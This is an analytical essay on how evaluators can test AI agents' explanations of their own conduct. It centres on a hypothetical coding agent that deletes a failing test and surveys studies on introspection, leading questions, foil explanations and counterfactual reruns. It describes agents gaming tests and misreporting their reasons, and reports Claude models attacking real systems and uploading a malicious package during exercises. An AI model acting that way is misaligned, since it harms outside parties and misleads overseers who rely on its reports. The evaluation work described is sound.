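Both studies could be right despite their different results, because they ask for different things and cover different behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* asks for the reasons behind one answer and tests them on similar cases, while *Strangers to Themselves* asks for rates across varied situations. A model has little reason to misdescribe how it classifies a patient, but most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations involve conduct that training discourages. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas, which fits the idea that models explain themselves less well on sensitive subjects.

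Blandfort and Pawar's uncertainty range for the difference between asking about the model and asking about AI agents in general runs from −0.10 to +0.03. This range allows for a small advantage, which is all the other study found. The two studies' scales aren't directly comparable, so it's unclear whether the effects are the same size.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats its result as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but its main comparison uses explainers from other model families, so Song and colleagues' objection applies. A near-twin of the model might have explained its answers just as well. Testing a near-twin would do more to settle the disagreement than adding more models from other families.

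These results suggest that if the evaluator has already asked another capable model to explain the transcript with the deleted test, the agent's own explanation will probably add only a little. She also can't know whether this is one of the cases where the agent's explanation misleads.

### Asking what would have changed the act

She might instead ask the agent, "What would have had to be different for you to leave the test alone?" Ericsson and Simon distrusted such questions when put to people, but a model might be able to work out the answer.

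*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models with three simple prediction tasks. In one, a model judged whether a house's price was above $1.5 million from its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Because there were so few features, the researchers could run the model on every combination and find exactly where its answer changed.

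When researchers asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. That answer is correct, but giving it requires no knowledge of o3. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On a task about income, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only 14.9% of the time.

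A coding agent could give a similarly safe answer, such as "I would have left the test alone if you had told me not to touch it." This is probably true whether the agent wanted a passing score or thought the test was obsolete, so it doesn't help the evaluator choose between those two explanations. She needs to know whether removing the old comment would have been enough to make the agent leave the test alone, and the models got that kind of precise question wrong.

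The study didn't include other models making the same predictions, so it doesn't measure whether a model knows more about its behaviour than another reader does. Another reader might have done even worse. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear lead.

### Fluent self-criticism

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* gives a reason for caution about treating a detailed, self-critical explanation as a sign that a model has looked inward. DeepSeek V4, the model that often mentioned stereotypes when it explained its mistakes, had matched only 23% of the texts to the right author, when guessing would average 33%. Its average stated confidence was 88%. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 attempts. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, with an average confidence of 67%.

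The models explained themselves only after the researcher had told them the correct ages. By then, any reader who knew the texts, the guesses and the correct ages could have suggested that the model had relied on a stereotype. The researcher didn't ask a second model to explain the guesses, so DeepSeek's diagnosis may be correct without being evidence of privileged access.

The study used only three texts, and DeepSeek's result is weak evidence that it does worse than chance. The model also had no opportunity to learn from its own diagnosis. Even so, the example shows that a model can describe a bias well and still be badly affected by it. An agent that gives a thoughtful account of why it cheats on tests may be just as likely to cheat next time.

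Taking the blame after the fact is also compatible with the denials that Blandfort and Pawar found. The models they studied were predicting misconduct that nobody had yet shown them, while these models were explaining errors that the researcher had just pointed out. An agent might deny that it would ever delete a test, then readily criticise itself when shown the deletion.

### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

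Comparing predictions with behaviour can show that a model's statements are accurate, but it can't show whether they depend on what caused the behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for that dependence inside the network. They call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour, which is a weaker sense of the word than the one used so far. They call it grounded if it also arises from the process it describes.

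Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters. Each character gave random weights to five features, such as a washing machine's noise and price, so common sense was no help in guessing them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each version how much weight it gave each feature. Some versions chose well but reported the weights badly, while others did both well.

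The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions is 1 if both tasks rely on the same components to the same degree. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

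Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate reporters. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues think accurate reports may require the model to store its preferences early enough for later steps to put them into words.

As a further check, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the full effect. This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than the similarity score, because they changed the network and observed the result.

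The method can distinguish the two groups on average, but their scores overlap too much to classify every model. High similarity is good evidence that a model reports accurately, while low similarity is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for reasons unconnected with its choices.

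For the deleted test, an evaluator could check whether the components that led to the delete command also lead the agent to name the old comment as its reason. This would bear directly on whether the agent's account depends on the cause. But some overlap is likely even if the agent made its reason up, since it has to process the comment both when it acts and when it explains. Atkinson and colleagues could allow for this because each accurate reporter had a matched partner that reported badly. An evaluator with only one agent has no such partner, so they wouldn't know how much overlap to expect from a made-up reason.

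## How the evaluator's questions and categories shape the answer

An agent gives its account in reply to a question, and the question can supply part of the answer. Suppose that neither A nor B is right about the deleted test. The agent's instructions allowed it forty commands, it had used thirty-eight, and with more left it would have tried a third repair. The evaluator's questions could lead her away from this in four ways:

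- She supplies an explanation and the agent accepts it. "You deleted the test to get a passing score, right?" invites a yes.
- She offers a closed list that omits the true cause. If she asks whether the agent wanted a passing score or thought the test was obsolete, it will probably pick one.
- She uses a word that presupposes a motive. "Why did you cheat?" asks the agent to explain something it may not have done.
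- She asks an open question, and the agent answers in words it learned from people writing about AI. It may say that it was "reward hacking", the researchers' term for getting a good score without doing the intended task, because that is what such texts call deleting a test.

Better wording can fix a leading question, a short list of options or a loaded word, but it does much less about the vocabulary the agent learned in training.

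### Guessing what the questioner wants

Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that participants in an experiment try to work out its purpose and then behave in ways that support the researcher's hypothesis. He called the cues that convey this hypothesis demand characteristics. They include the instructions, the laboratory, campus rumours and the procedure itself. For example, if a researcher gives the same test before and after a treatment, participants can guess that their scores ought to change.

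Orne wanted to find a task that people would refuse to do, so he gave them about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 sums on each, and had them tear up every finished sheet before starting the next. They went on for hours. Afterwards they gave the pointless work a meaning, explaining that it must have been a test of endurance or something similar. This evidence is informal, because each group had only three or four people.

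Even a neutral question gives cues of this kind to an agent commenting on its own transcript. People rarely ask an agent why it did something unremarkable, so "Why did you delete the test?" suggests that something was wrong with the deletion.

Cues that reveal an evaluator's hypothesis don't always change behaviour. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the effects under study. It also cites a framework that separates knowing the hypothesis from wanting to comply with it. Orne suspected that people who notice very obvious cues can lean the other way to be honest.

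The evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of her cues. She could adapt the design of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which gives agents the same task under two descriptions. One presents the task as a replication of a well-known study, such as Asch's conformity experiment, and the other presents it as a routine exercise. Some versions also replace the textbook material with invented material, such as strings of symbols instead of lines of different lengths.

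Similarly, she could describe her questions about the deletion as part of a misconduct investigation in some runs, and as material for the project's change log in others. The deletion is the same in both cases, so if the agent's reasons differ consistently, the description of the interview must have caused the difference.

### An explanation the agent only has to accept

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how the form of a question affects agreement in 106 language models. The models had to answer questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take, with only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out.

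The table gives the average share of yes answers. In each row, the neutral question becomes a statement that ends in "right?" or "maybe?"

| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, the models agreed less when the user sounded sure and more when the user sounded tentative. With the first wording, older releases in five of six model families were at least as likely to answer "yes" to a question ending in "right?" as to the neutral question, and the newest were less likely. The rate of "yes" answers changed by +4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so part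 of it was a tendency to write "yes".

What the user wanted still affected the newer models' answers. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points compared with the neutral question. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly.

An evaluator who expects "right?" to draw out a false yes could therefore be wrong about a recent model. She may get more agreement by writing, "I've concluded that you wanted a passing score. Is that correct?" But it's uncertain how far these results apply to her case, because the models were judging a user's everyday choices, which have no correct answer, rather than explaining their own conduct. Wu's models often caught a false statement about their choice but gave up the choice when a user disagreed, which also suggests that different kinds of pressure have different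 effects.

A "no" can also be hard to interpret. Someone read 47 of the longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals to choose or some version of "it depends". If the agent answers "no" to explanation A, it may be rejecting A or declining to give a simple answer.

### A list without the right answer

In 1947, the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans for their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. They could say that it would be a good move for the United States, that individual states should decide, that it was all right for foreign countries, or that it had no value. About 70% claimed to have an opinion.

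Gill's respondents had no opinion to report, but the list led them to report one. An agent that has run short of commands has the opposite problem when the evaluator offers it only A and B. It may have something accurate to report that isn't on the list. Its choice may still show which of the two is closer, but the evaluator can't tell from the choice that both are wrong.

A list of options can favour one of them even when the list is complete. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, studied ten models that process both text and images. In one task, a model saw either a film's plot summary or its poster, named the film's genres, and predicted which genres it would name if it had both. The researchers then supplied both and compared the new answer with the prediction. In the median case, the extra material changed the answer for 70.1% of films, while the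 model had predicted a change for only 9.6%.

The prompt might have caused some of this gap. It told the models to repeat their genres if the missing material would not change them, and called that the expected answer whenever the material would add nothing. Javadov and colleagues therefore tested four other wordings on two of the models. These are the median results for the film task:

| Wording | Predicted change |
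|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% |
| Without the sentence about the expected answer | 32.0% |
| Reworded and reordered, without that sentence | 20.9% |
| With both outcomes described as equally expected | 17.6% |
| Original, with the two final options in reverse order | 9.7% |

The actual rate of change for these two models was 68.8%. Removing one sentence from the prompt tripled the predicted rate but left it below half the actual rate, so the prompt accounts for only part of the error. In two other tasks, where the text and the image contained the same information, the models predicted almost no change under any wording.

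The evaluator could easily write a sentence like the one in the original prompt. For example, "If the comment made no difference, just say so" may make the model more likely to give that answer whether or not the comment mattered, even though the request sounds fair.

### Words that presuppose a motive

Calling the deletion "cheating" implies more than explanation A does, because an agent can't cheat without some idea that it is breaking a rule. If the agent answers "I cheated because the repairs kept failing", the reason may be its own, but the idea that it cheated came from the evaluator.

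*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested how far a suggestive description can change what models report about themselves. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason, so the task was impossible. With each action, the model described its current state in words and rated it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

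In one condition, the models could also use a tool that supposedly returned them to a neutral processing state. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain or resistance", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. In a control condition, a tool that checked whether the system was working produced smaller drops, but for GPT-5.1 the difference between the two tools could have been due to chance.

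To find out which text was responsible, Szeider kept the original description but made the tool's reply more neutral. The average drop was 1.29 points, about the same as before. The new reply still included a statement that the model's processing state had been reset, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the description's effect.

Telling the models to ignore such language didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported less distress after using the tool. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

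Szeider argues that a faithful self-report should stay the same when only the description changes. But the models were rating their own state, not the chance of success, and the description might have changed that state. Szeider acknowledges this and compares it to a placebo, since a patient who feels less pain after a sugar pill may be reporting the pain accurately. Whether or not the state changed, the ratings were poor evidence about the task. The models' own words changed less than their ratings, and the change was not significant, though Szeider sorted the words only into positive, negative and neutral.

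When an evaluator asks a model why it deleted a file, her wording can't change the cause of the deletion. If the model gives different causes when asked "Why did you cheat?" and "Why did you remove the file?", at least one of the answers is wrong or incomplete.

Softer wording may make one model more candid, but it may have no effect on another or persuade it to admit something false. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote their questions about misconduct in informal language and added that models do this all the time. Some models then stopped flatly denying misconduct, but others did not. Promising anonymity or asking in the third person did not stop the denials.

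### Whose categories the agent uses

The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms "etic" and "emic", from the endings of "phonetic" and "phonemic", for two ways of describing what people do. An etic description uses an outside observer's categories, and an emic description uses the insiders' own. For example, the "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air that the "p" in "spin" lacks. A recording shows the difference, but English speakers treat the two as the same sound. In Hindi, this difference can change the meaning of a word.

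"Reward hacking", "cheating" and "misalignment" are outsiders' categories, which people devised to describe what AI systems or other people do. If the agent uses one of these words in reply to an open question, it may only be applying a term that it and the evaluator learned from the same papers.

It is less clear whether a model has any insiders' categories. All its words come from human text and from the people who trained it, but people also learn their words from others, so the origin of the words doesn't settle the question. The 18-year-old in Nisbett and Wilson's example didn't invent the idea of a good party, but it was his own in the sense that it affected what he enjoyed.

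Pike's example suggests a similar test for a model. English speakers can treat two versions of a sound alike without having a name for it, and a linguist can discover this from how they respond. Suppose the agent deletes tests under old comments, skips style rules marked as outdated and ignores expired notices, but follows current ones. Then it treats "out of date" as a category, whatever reasons it gives. If it instead removes anything that prevents a passing score, old or new, its category is closer to "obstacle".

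A model could therefore have insiders' categories that it can't put into words. It could also use a human category both when it acts and when it explains itself. In that case, "obsolete" would be the right word even though it came from people. Asking the model can suggest which categories to look for, but evaluators have to check its behaviour to see whether it uses them.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of category affects how well self-reports predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models two kinds of questionnaire from human psychology. One measured the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits such as conscientiousness, with statements like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other covered the model's attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, such as whether it intended to turn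 over cards carefully in a card game. The models then did the tasks.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers correlated at 0.67 with behaviour in an honesty test, which measured how well calibrated the models' confidence was. The correlation was 0.47 for sycophancy (a tendency to go along with others) and 0.22 for risk-taking. For the Big Five, the best correlations on these tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07.

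Models may still have Big Five traits despite the poor result, because broad traits are weak predictors of specific acts in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest designing questionnaires for language models instead of borrowing them from human psychology. An evaluator would therefore do better to ask about deleting failing tests in a project like this one than to ask whether the agent is honest.

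More specific questions can still produce misleading answers. In a test of implicit bias, models reported a stronger intention to avoid bias in the conditions where they gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59.

Kocielnik and colleagues also moved the questionnaire into a separate conversation. The correlation between answers and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models answered the sycophancy questions fairly similarly in both set-ups but behaved differently, so the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. If an evaluator asks an agent whether it deletes tests and then watches it work in the same conversation, her question may affect what it does.

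### Better interviews and their limits

The evaluator can avoid suggesting an explanation by first asking an open question, such as "What led to the deletion of this test?" But the agent's answer then becomes part of the conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that earlier answers influence later ones in ways that depend on the model, the release and the opening instructions. If the agent first calls the test obsolete and then rejects explanation A, it may only be staying consistent with its first answer. She can reduce this problem by asking each question in a fresh copy of the original transcript. An open question also doesn't remove the influence of the agent's learned vocabulary, and it may get only a vague reply.

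When the evaluator does mention explanations, she can offer several and vary their order. This evens out the effect of position only over many runs. In the film task, reversing the options hardly mattered, but the sentence about the expected answer did. Varying the order doesn't help if one explanation is more flattering than the others or if the true cause is missing from the list.

Adding "none of these" and "I cannot tell" lets the agent say that the list is wrong or that it doesn't know. But it may rarely use these options, or may use them to avoid an awkward question. Blandfort and Pawar tried a protocol that gave models a deniable way to answer questions about misconduct. It helped predict sycophancy in only one model, because of how often that model chose the evasive answer and not because it became more honest. If the agent answers "I cannot tell" about the deletion, the evaluator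 should check whether it gives the same answer about acts whose cause is obvious from the transcript.

She can also show the agent the same transcript, tell it that another agent produced it, and ask for an explanation. If the answers match, the agent may be relying on a general theory of coding agents. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes a similar comparison in Orne's research on hypnosis. He had some people pretend to be hypnotised and gave them the same cues as the hypnotised participants. If both groups behaved alike, the cues could account for the behaviour.

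Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with agents in general suggests that an agent's account of itself can match its account of other agents and still be correct, because a general theory can be true of that agent too. A difference between the two accounts doesn't prove that the agent has special knowledge of itself, since it may judge itself more kindly than others.

Someone who doesn't know which explanation the evaluator favours could conduct the interview. They would be less likely to hint at that explanation in follow-up questions or to stop as soon as the agent mentions it. Orne describes how easily a researcher can signal the answer they want. After an experiment with actors posing as participants, the researcher asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The participant says no, and neither of them pursues it, because a yes could mean throwing out the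 data.

But an interviewer who has read the transcript will probably think of A anyway, and one who hasn't may not know what to ask. Using another language model as the interviewer doesn't solve this, because that model may have learned the same ideas about coding agents.

Finally, the evaluator can publish her exact questions, including the opening instructions and the answer options. Javadov and colleagues published all 23 of their prompts, so readers can see the sentence about the expected answer and judge its effect. Publishing a bad question doesn't improve it, though, and a developer might train a model on the published questions. Parikh warns that the problem could then seem to have gone away in a test with fixed wording, even though the model still gave in to other wordings, and recommends changing the wording with each new release. The evaluator could publish her questions after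 the interviews and write new ones for the next model.

### Offering an explanation known to be false

The evaluator can estimate how often the agent agrees with false explanations by offering it foils, which are explanations she already knows are false. None of these remedies measures that.

In an invented experiment, she restores the transcript 30 times and asks, "Did you delete the test to get a passing score?" The agent says yes 27 times, which looks like strong support for A. She then restores it 30 more times and asks, "Did you delete the test because it was slowing down the other tests?" The agent says yes 24 times. But the deleted test ran in a fraction of a second, so it was not slowing anything down, and the agent had seen how long each test took.

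The agent said yes to the foil 24 times out of 30, so its estimated rate of false assent, the rate at which it accepts explanations that aren't true, is 80%. Even if A were false, she should have expected about 24 yeses to it, so 27 is only slightly more than the agent's general tendency to agree would produce. If the agent were equally likely to accept both explanations, a gap of three or more would still arise by chance in more than a third of such tests. Even if the agent accepts true explanations 90% of the time, a yes multiplies the odds of A by only 1.125, as in the earlier calculation. If it had accepted the foil only 6 times, its agreement with A would be much stronger evidence.

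The evaluator has to know from other evidence that the foil is false. She can't use B as the foil, because she is trying to find out whether B is false. She also can't conclude that an explanation is false because the agent rejected it, since that would assume the agent's answers are reliable. In this case, she relies on the running times.

A foil that is easy to disprove may lead to an underestimate of false assent. The agent could reject the story about the slow test by rereading the running times, but nothing in the transcript contradicts A so plainly. The agent might therefore accept A, even if A is false, more often than it accepts the foil. A more plausible foil would be a better comparison, but it would be harder to show that it is false. Using several foils that are about as detailed and unflattering as A helps, since an agent may be more willing to admit to impatience than to dishonesty.

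The evaluator should also word her questions about A and the foils in exactly the same way. Parikh found that the apparent effect of adding "right?" depended heavily on the neutral question used for comparison. If the evaluator asks "Was it A?" but presents a foil as "It was the slow test, right?", she can't tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the explanation or the wording.

Foils only measure how often the agent accepts false explanations, so an agent that rejects almost every explanation would do well on them. She also needs to know how often the agent accepts true explanations, which she can estimate from acts with an obvious cause. For example, if the programmer told the agent to open the pricing file and it did so at once, she can ask the agent whether it opened the file because of that instruction.

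### When a shaped answer is still evidence

Evaluators can learn from an agent's answers even if every question influences them. Orne thought that no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, but that researchers could study their effects. Evaluators can likewise study how their questions affect an agent's answers, for example by measuring how often it accepts false explanations. A yes is weak evidence from an agent that accepts 80% of false explanations and much stronger evidence from one that accepts 5%.

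Some answers are also informative because the question discouraged them. In the study by Javadov and colleagues, models had to say whether they had enough material to settle the question, and they seldom said no. In a driving task, each model saw three of a car's six camera views. When a model said these were insufficient, adding the other three changed its answer in a median of 100% of cases. Across all the questions, adding them changed only 28.7% of answers. There were only 55 questions, so the 100% figure is based on a handful of cases for each model.

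On the film task, by contrast, the corresponding figures were 77.6% and 70.1%. Most answers changed anyway, so a claim of insufficiency added little information. The evaluator has to compare the agent's rare admissions with what she would have expected without them, rather than assume that their rarity makes them valuable.

Measurements of bias can also partly carry over from one wording to another. Parikh's three wordings gave different average results, but models that resisted "right?" more than others in one wording tended to do so in the other two. The correlation with the first wording was 0.79 when both options were named and 0.56 for "Should I go with Luna?" The evaluator might therefore use foils to choose the less agreeable of two agents, but she shouldn't assume that a false-assent rate measured with one wording applies to another without checking.

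In the case where the agent was running out of commands, foils could show that its agreement with A means little, but they wouldn't reveal the cause. The evaluator would be more likely to find it by asking an open question, because the agent might then mention the limit of forty commands, which neither A nor B includes. If it did, she could confirm from the log that it had two commands left and test what it does when it has more.

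## Testing both explanations by changing the situation

An interview only tells the evaluator what the agent says about the deleted test. To find out what made the agent delete it, she can run a counterfactual test, in which she changes the situation and runs the agent again. Explanations A and B both fit the transcript, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent would do in a changed situation, so the result can help her choose between them.

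Researchers already check models' explanations this way. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025) mentions a counterfactual test proposed by Atanasova and colleagues in 2023 and a correlational version proposed by Siegel and colleagues in 2024. Both tests change the input to see whether a model's explanation identifies what influenced its prediction.

### What A and B predict

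Suppose the agent's instructions included the sentence "Your work will be scored by the share of tests that pass." The evaluator first writes down what each explanation implies. If the agent wanted a passing score (A), it should delete the test less often when that sentence is removed, and whether the test is out of date shouldn't matter much. If it thought the test was obsolete (B), it should delete the test less often when it knows the test is current, and the scoring sentence shouldn't matter much.

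She prepares two edited versions of the task. In one, she removes the scoring sentence and changes nothing else. In the other, she keeps that sentence and adds a note below the old comment that says "Checked last week, this test matches the current pricing rules." She decides in advance what counts as a deletion, because an agent could leave the test in the file but mark it to be skipped. She then runs the original and both edited versions 30 times each. The counts here are invented.

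| Version of the task | Deletions if A is right | Deletions if B is right | Deletions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 18 |
| No mention of scoring | Fewer | About the same | 3 |
| Note that the test is current | About the same | Fewer | 17 |

Both results favour A. The drop from 18 to 3 is far too large to be chance, and there is no reason to expect it under B. The note made almost no difference, although under B it should have prevented many of the deletions. If the agent said it deleted the test because the test was obsolete, the evaluator now has good reason to doubt that this is usually why it does so.

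The second result is imprecise because each version was run only 30 times. The note's true effect could be anything from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 22, so the agent's view of the test could still account for some deletions. To narrow that range to about 10 points either way, she would need nearly 190 runs of each version.

She also has to check that the agent read the note. If it never opened that part of the file, the 17 deletions are not evidence for or against B.

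### What the counts leave open

The experiment is about what the agent tends to do, but the evaluator started with a single deletion. The counts do give her a rough idea of how likely it is that this deletion depended on the scoring sentence. The agent deleted the test in 18 of 30 runs with the sentence and in 3 of 30 without it. If she could repeat the same 18 runs without the sentence, she would expect at most about 3 of them to still end in a deletion:

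share of deletions that needed the sentence ≥ (18 − 3) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83

So the original deletion probably wouldn't have happened without the sentence, but it could be one of the exceptions. The estimate also assumes that the original run was typical. If its transcript contains something the other runs lack, such as a misread error message, the average may not apply to it.

The result also doesn't show why the sentence mattered. The agent may have wanted the score, as A claims, or it may have taken the sentence to mean that the programmer cared only about the number of passing tests and wouldn't mind a deletion, which would be closer to an honest mistake. Removing the sentence should reduce deletions in either case, so the evaluator needs another edit to tell the two explanations apart. She could keep the scoring sentence and add that other people rely on every test in the file. An agent that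 had misread the programmer's wishes should then delete the test less often, while one that only wanted the score might keep deleting it.

Neither version changes the forty-command limit, which could have been the real cause in the earlier example. The evaluator can test only the explanations she has thought of.

### Renaming two parameters

Tests like these take a lot of work by hand. *Would this change your answer?*, an August 2026 paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a system called CHIVE that automates them, from finding a strange behaviour to explaining it. CHIVE works in four stages:

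1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model, the investigator, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how the rate changes. In the thorough version, it does this about 10 to 15 times.
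4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

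The script's author had named the two numbers "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. That edit alone could have worked for another reason, such as short names being easier to follow. But "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while the longer names "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The investigator concluded that Gemma relied on what the names suggested.

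In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. An evaluator who saw only the invented name could easily have taken it for deliberate deception.

The researchers rely only on the measured changes, because many of CHIVE's written explanations probably leave out a cause or are partly wrong. Similarly, anyone who doubts that Gemma "relies on" the names still has to explain the drop from 26 to 1.

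### Predicting an experiment without running it

Someone who knows why a model did something should be able to predict what it will do when the situation changes. The researchers used this idea to test three interpretability tools. They turned CHIVE's experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

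A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Other predictors could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, up to five times. One tool, an activation oracle, answers questions about the activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

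None of the tools helped. The researchers measured how often a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. With Gemma as the model under study, the tools changed this figure by −0.012 to +0.004, which is consistent with no effect. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictors used the tools.

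The predictors did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the right answer. In other cases the output was misleading or left out what mattered. The output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but so did the transcript. The autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

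For the deleted test, a tool might report that the idea of an obsolete test was active just before the delete command. The evaluator already knows from the chain of thought that the agent had considered this idea, and the tool's report wouldn't show that the agent deleted the test because of it.

The researchers also looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led people to the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. An agent that names the right cause of its own behaviour may therefore have made a good guess, which is much easier than telling which of several good guesses is correct.

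The researchers draw limited conclusions from the null result. They tested only tools that read activations, and they didn't let the predictors change anything, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running it, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done. Most of the behaviours were also simple mistakes or odd choices, rather than the deliberate deception that worries developers most.

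A commenter on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, says the result makes him less confident in the tools but does not test the strongest case for them. The study got its correct answers by editing prompts, so it covered only behaviours that prompt edits could explain. The commenter, apparently co-author Samuel Marks, expects the tools to be most useful where such edits are hard to make, for example when a model behaves well only because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested.

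### Beliefs that contain a prediction

Companies that release models often describe what a model believed when it misbehaved. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* quotes the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", and points out that this is reassuring only because it suggests the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. The claim about belief therefore implies a counterfactual that researchers could test.

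Explanation B can be tested in the same way. "It thought the test was obsolete" excuses the agent only if it would have left a current test alone. In the invented experiment, the agent deleted the test in 17 of 30 runs even with a note that the test was current. It may well have believed the test was obsolete in the original run, but that belief seems to have made little difference to what it did.

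One such claim arose in 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic explained that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it acknowledged that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and reported experiments that tested the explanation.

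In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. If it acted only because it believed this, signs of a real system should have made it hold back. The researchers restarted it from two earlier points in the transcript and changed the output it had just received. Some versions made the system look more real, for example by adding genuine certificate information, and others made it look more like a simulation.

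The edits changed what the model said about its situation but had no clear effect on what it did. At the second point, when the model was about to commit to the upload, the signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, whichever version it saw. At the earlier point, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%.

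The researchers then added a line to the output to tell the model that the system was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. In the reruns, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest belief explanation, that the model attacked because it had no idea the target might be real. Its stated belief may still have mattered, because a model can admit that something may be real and still think it probably isn't, and the one line that left no room for doubt did stop the original plan. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

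The model may also have continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. This fits the explanation, although a model could also follow an older instruction less reliably for other reasons.

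### A real company or a permitted one

Two explanations are easier to compare in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In its chain of thought, the model described the website as real. When researchers replayed the transcript and interrupted it to ask about this, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. It may therefore have attacked because it thought it was allowed to, not because it mistook the company for a simulation.

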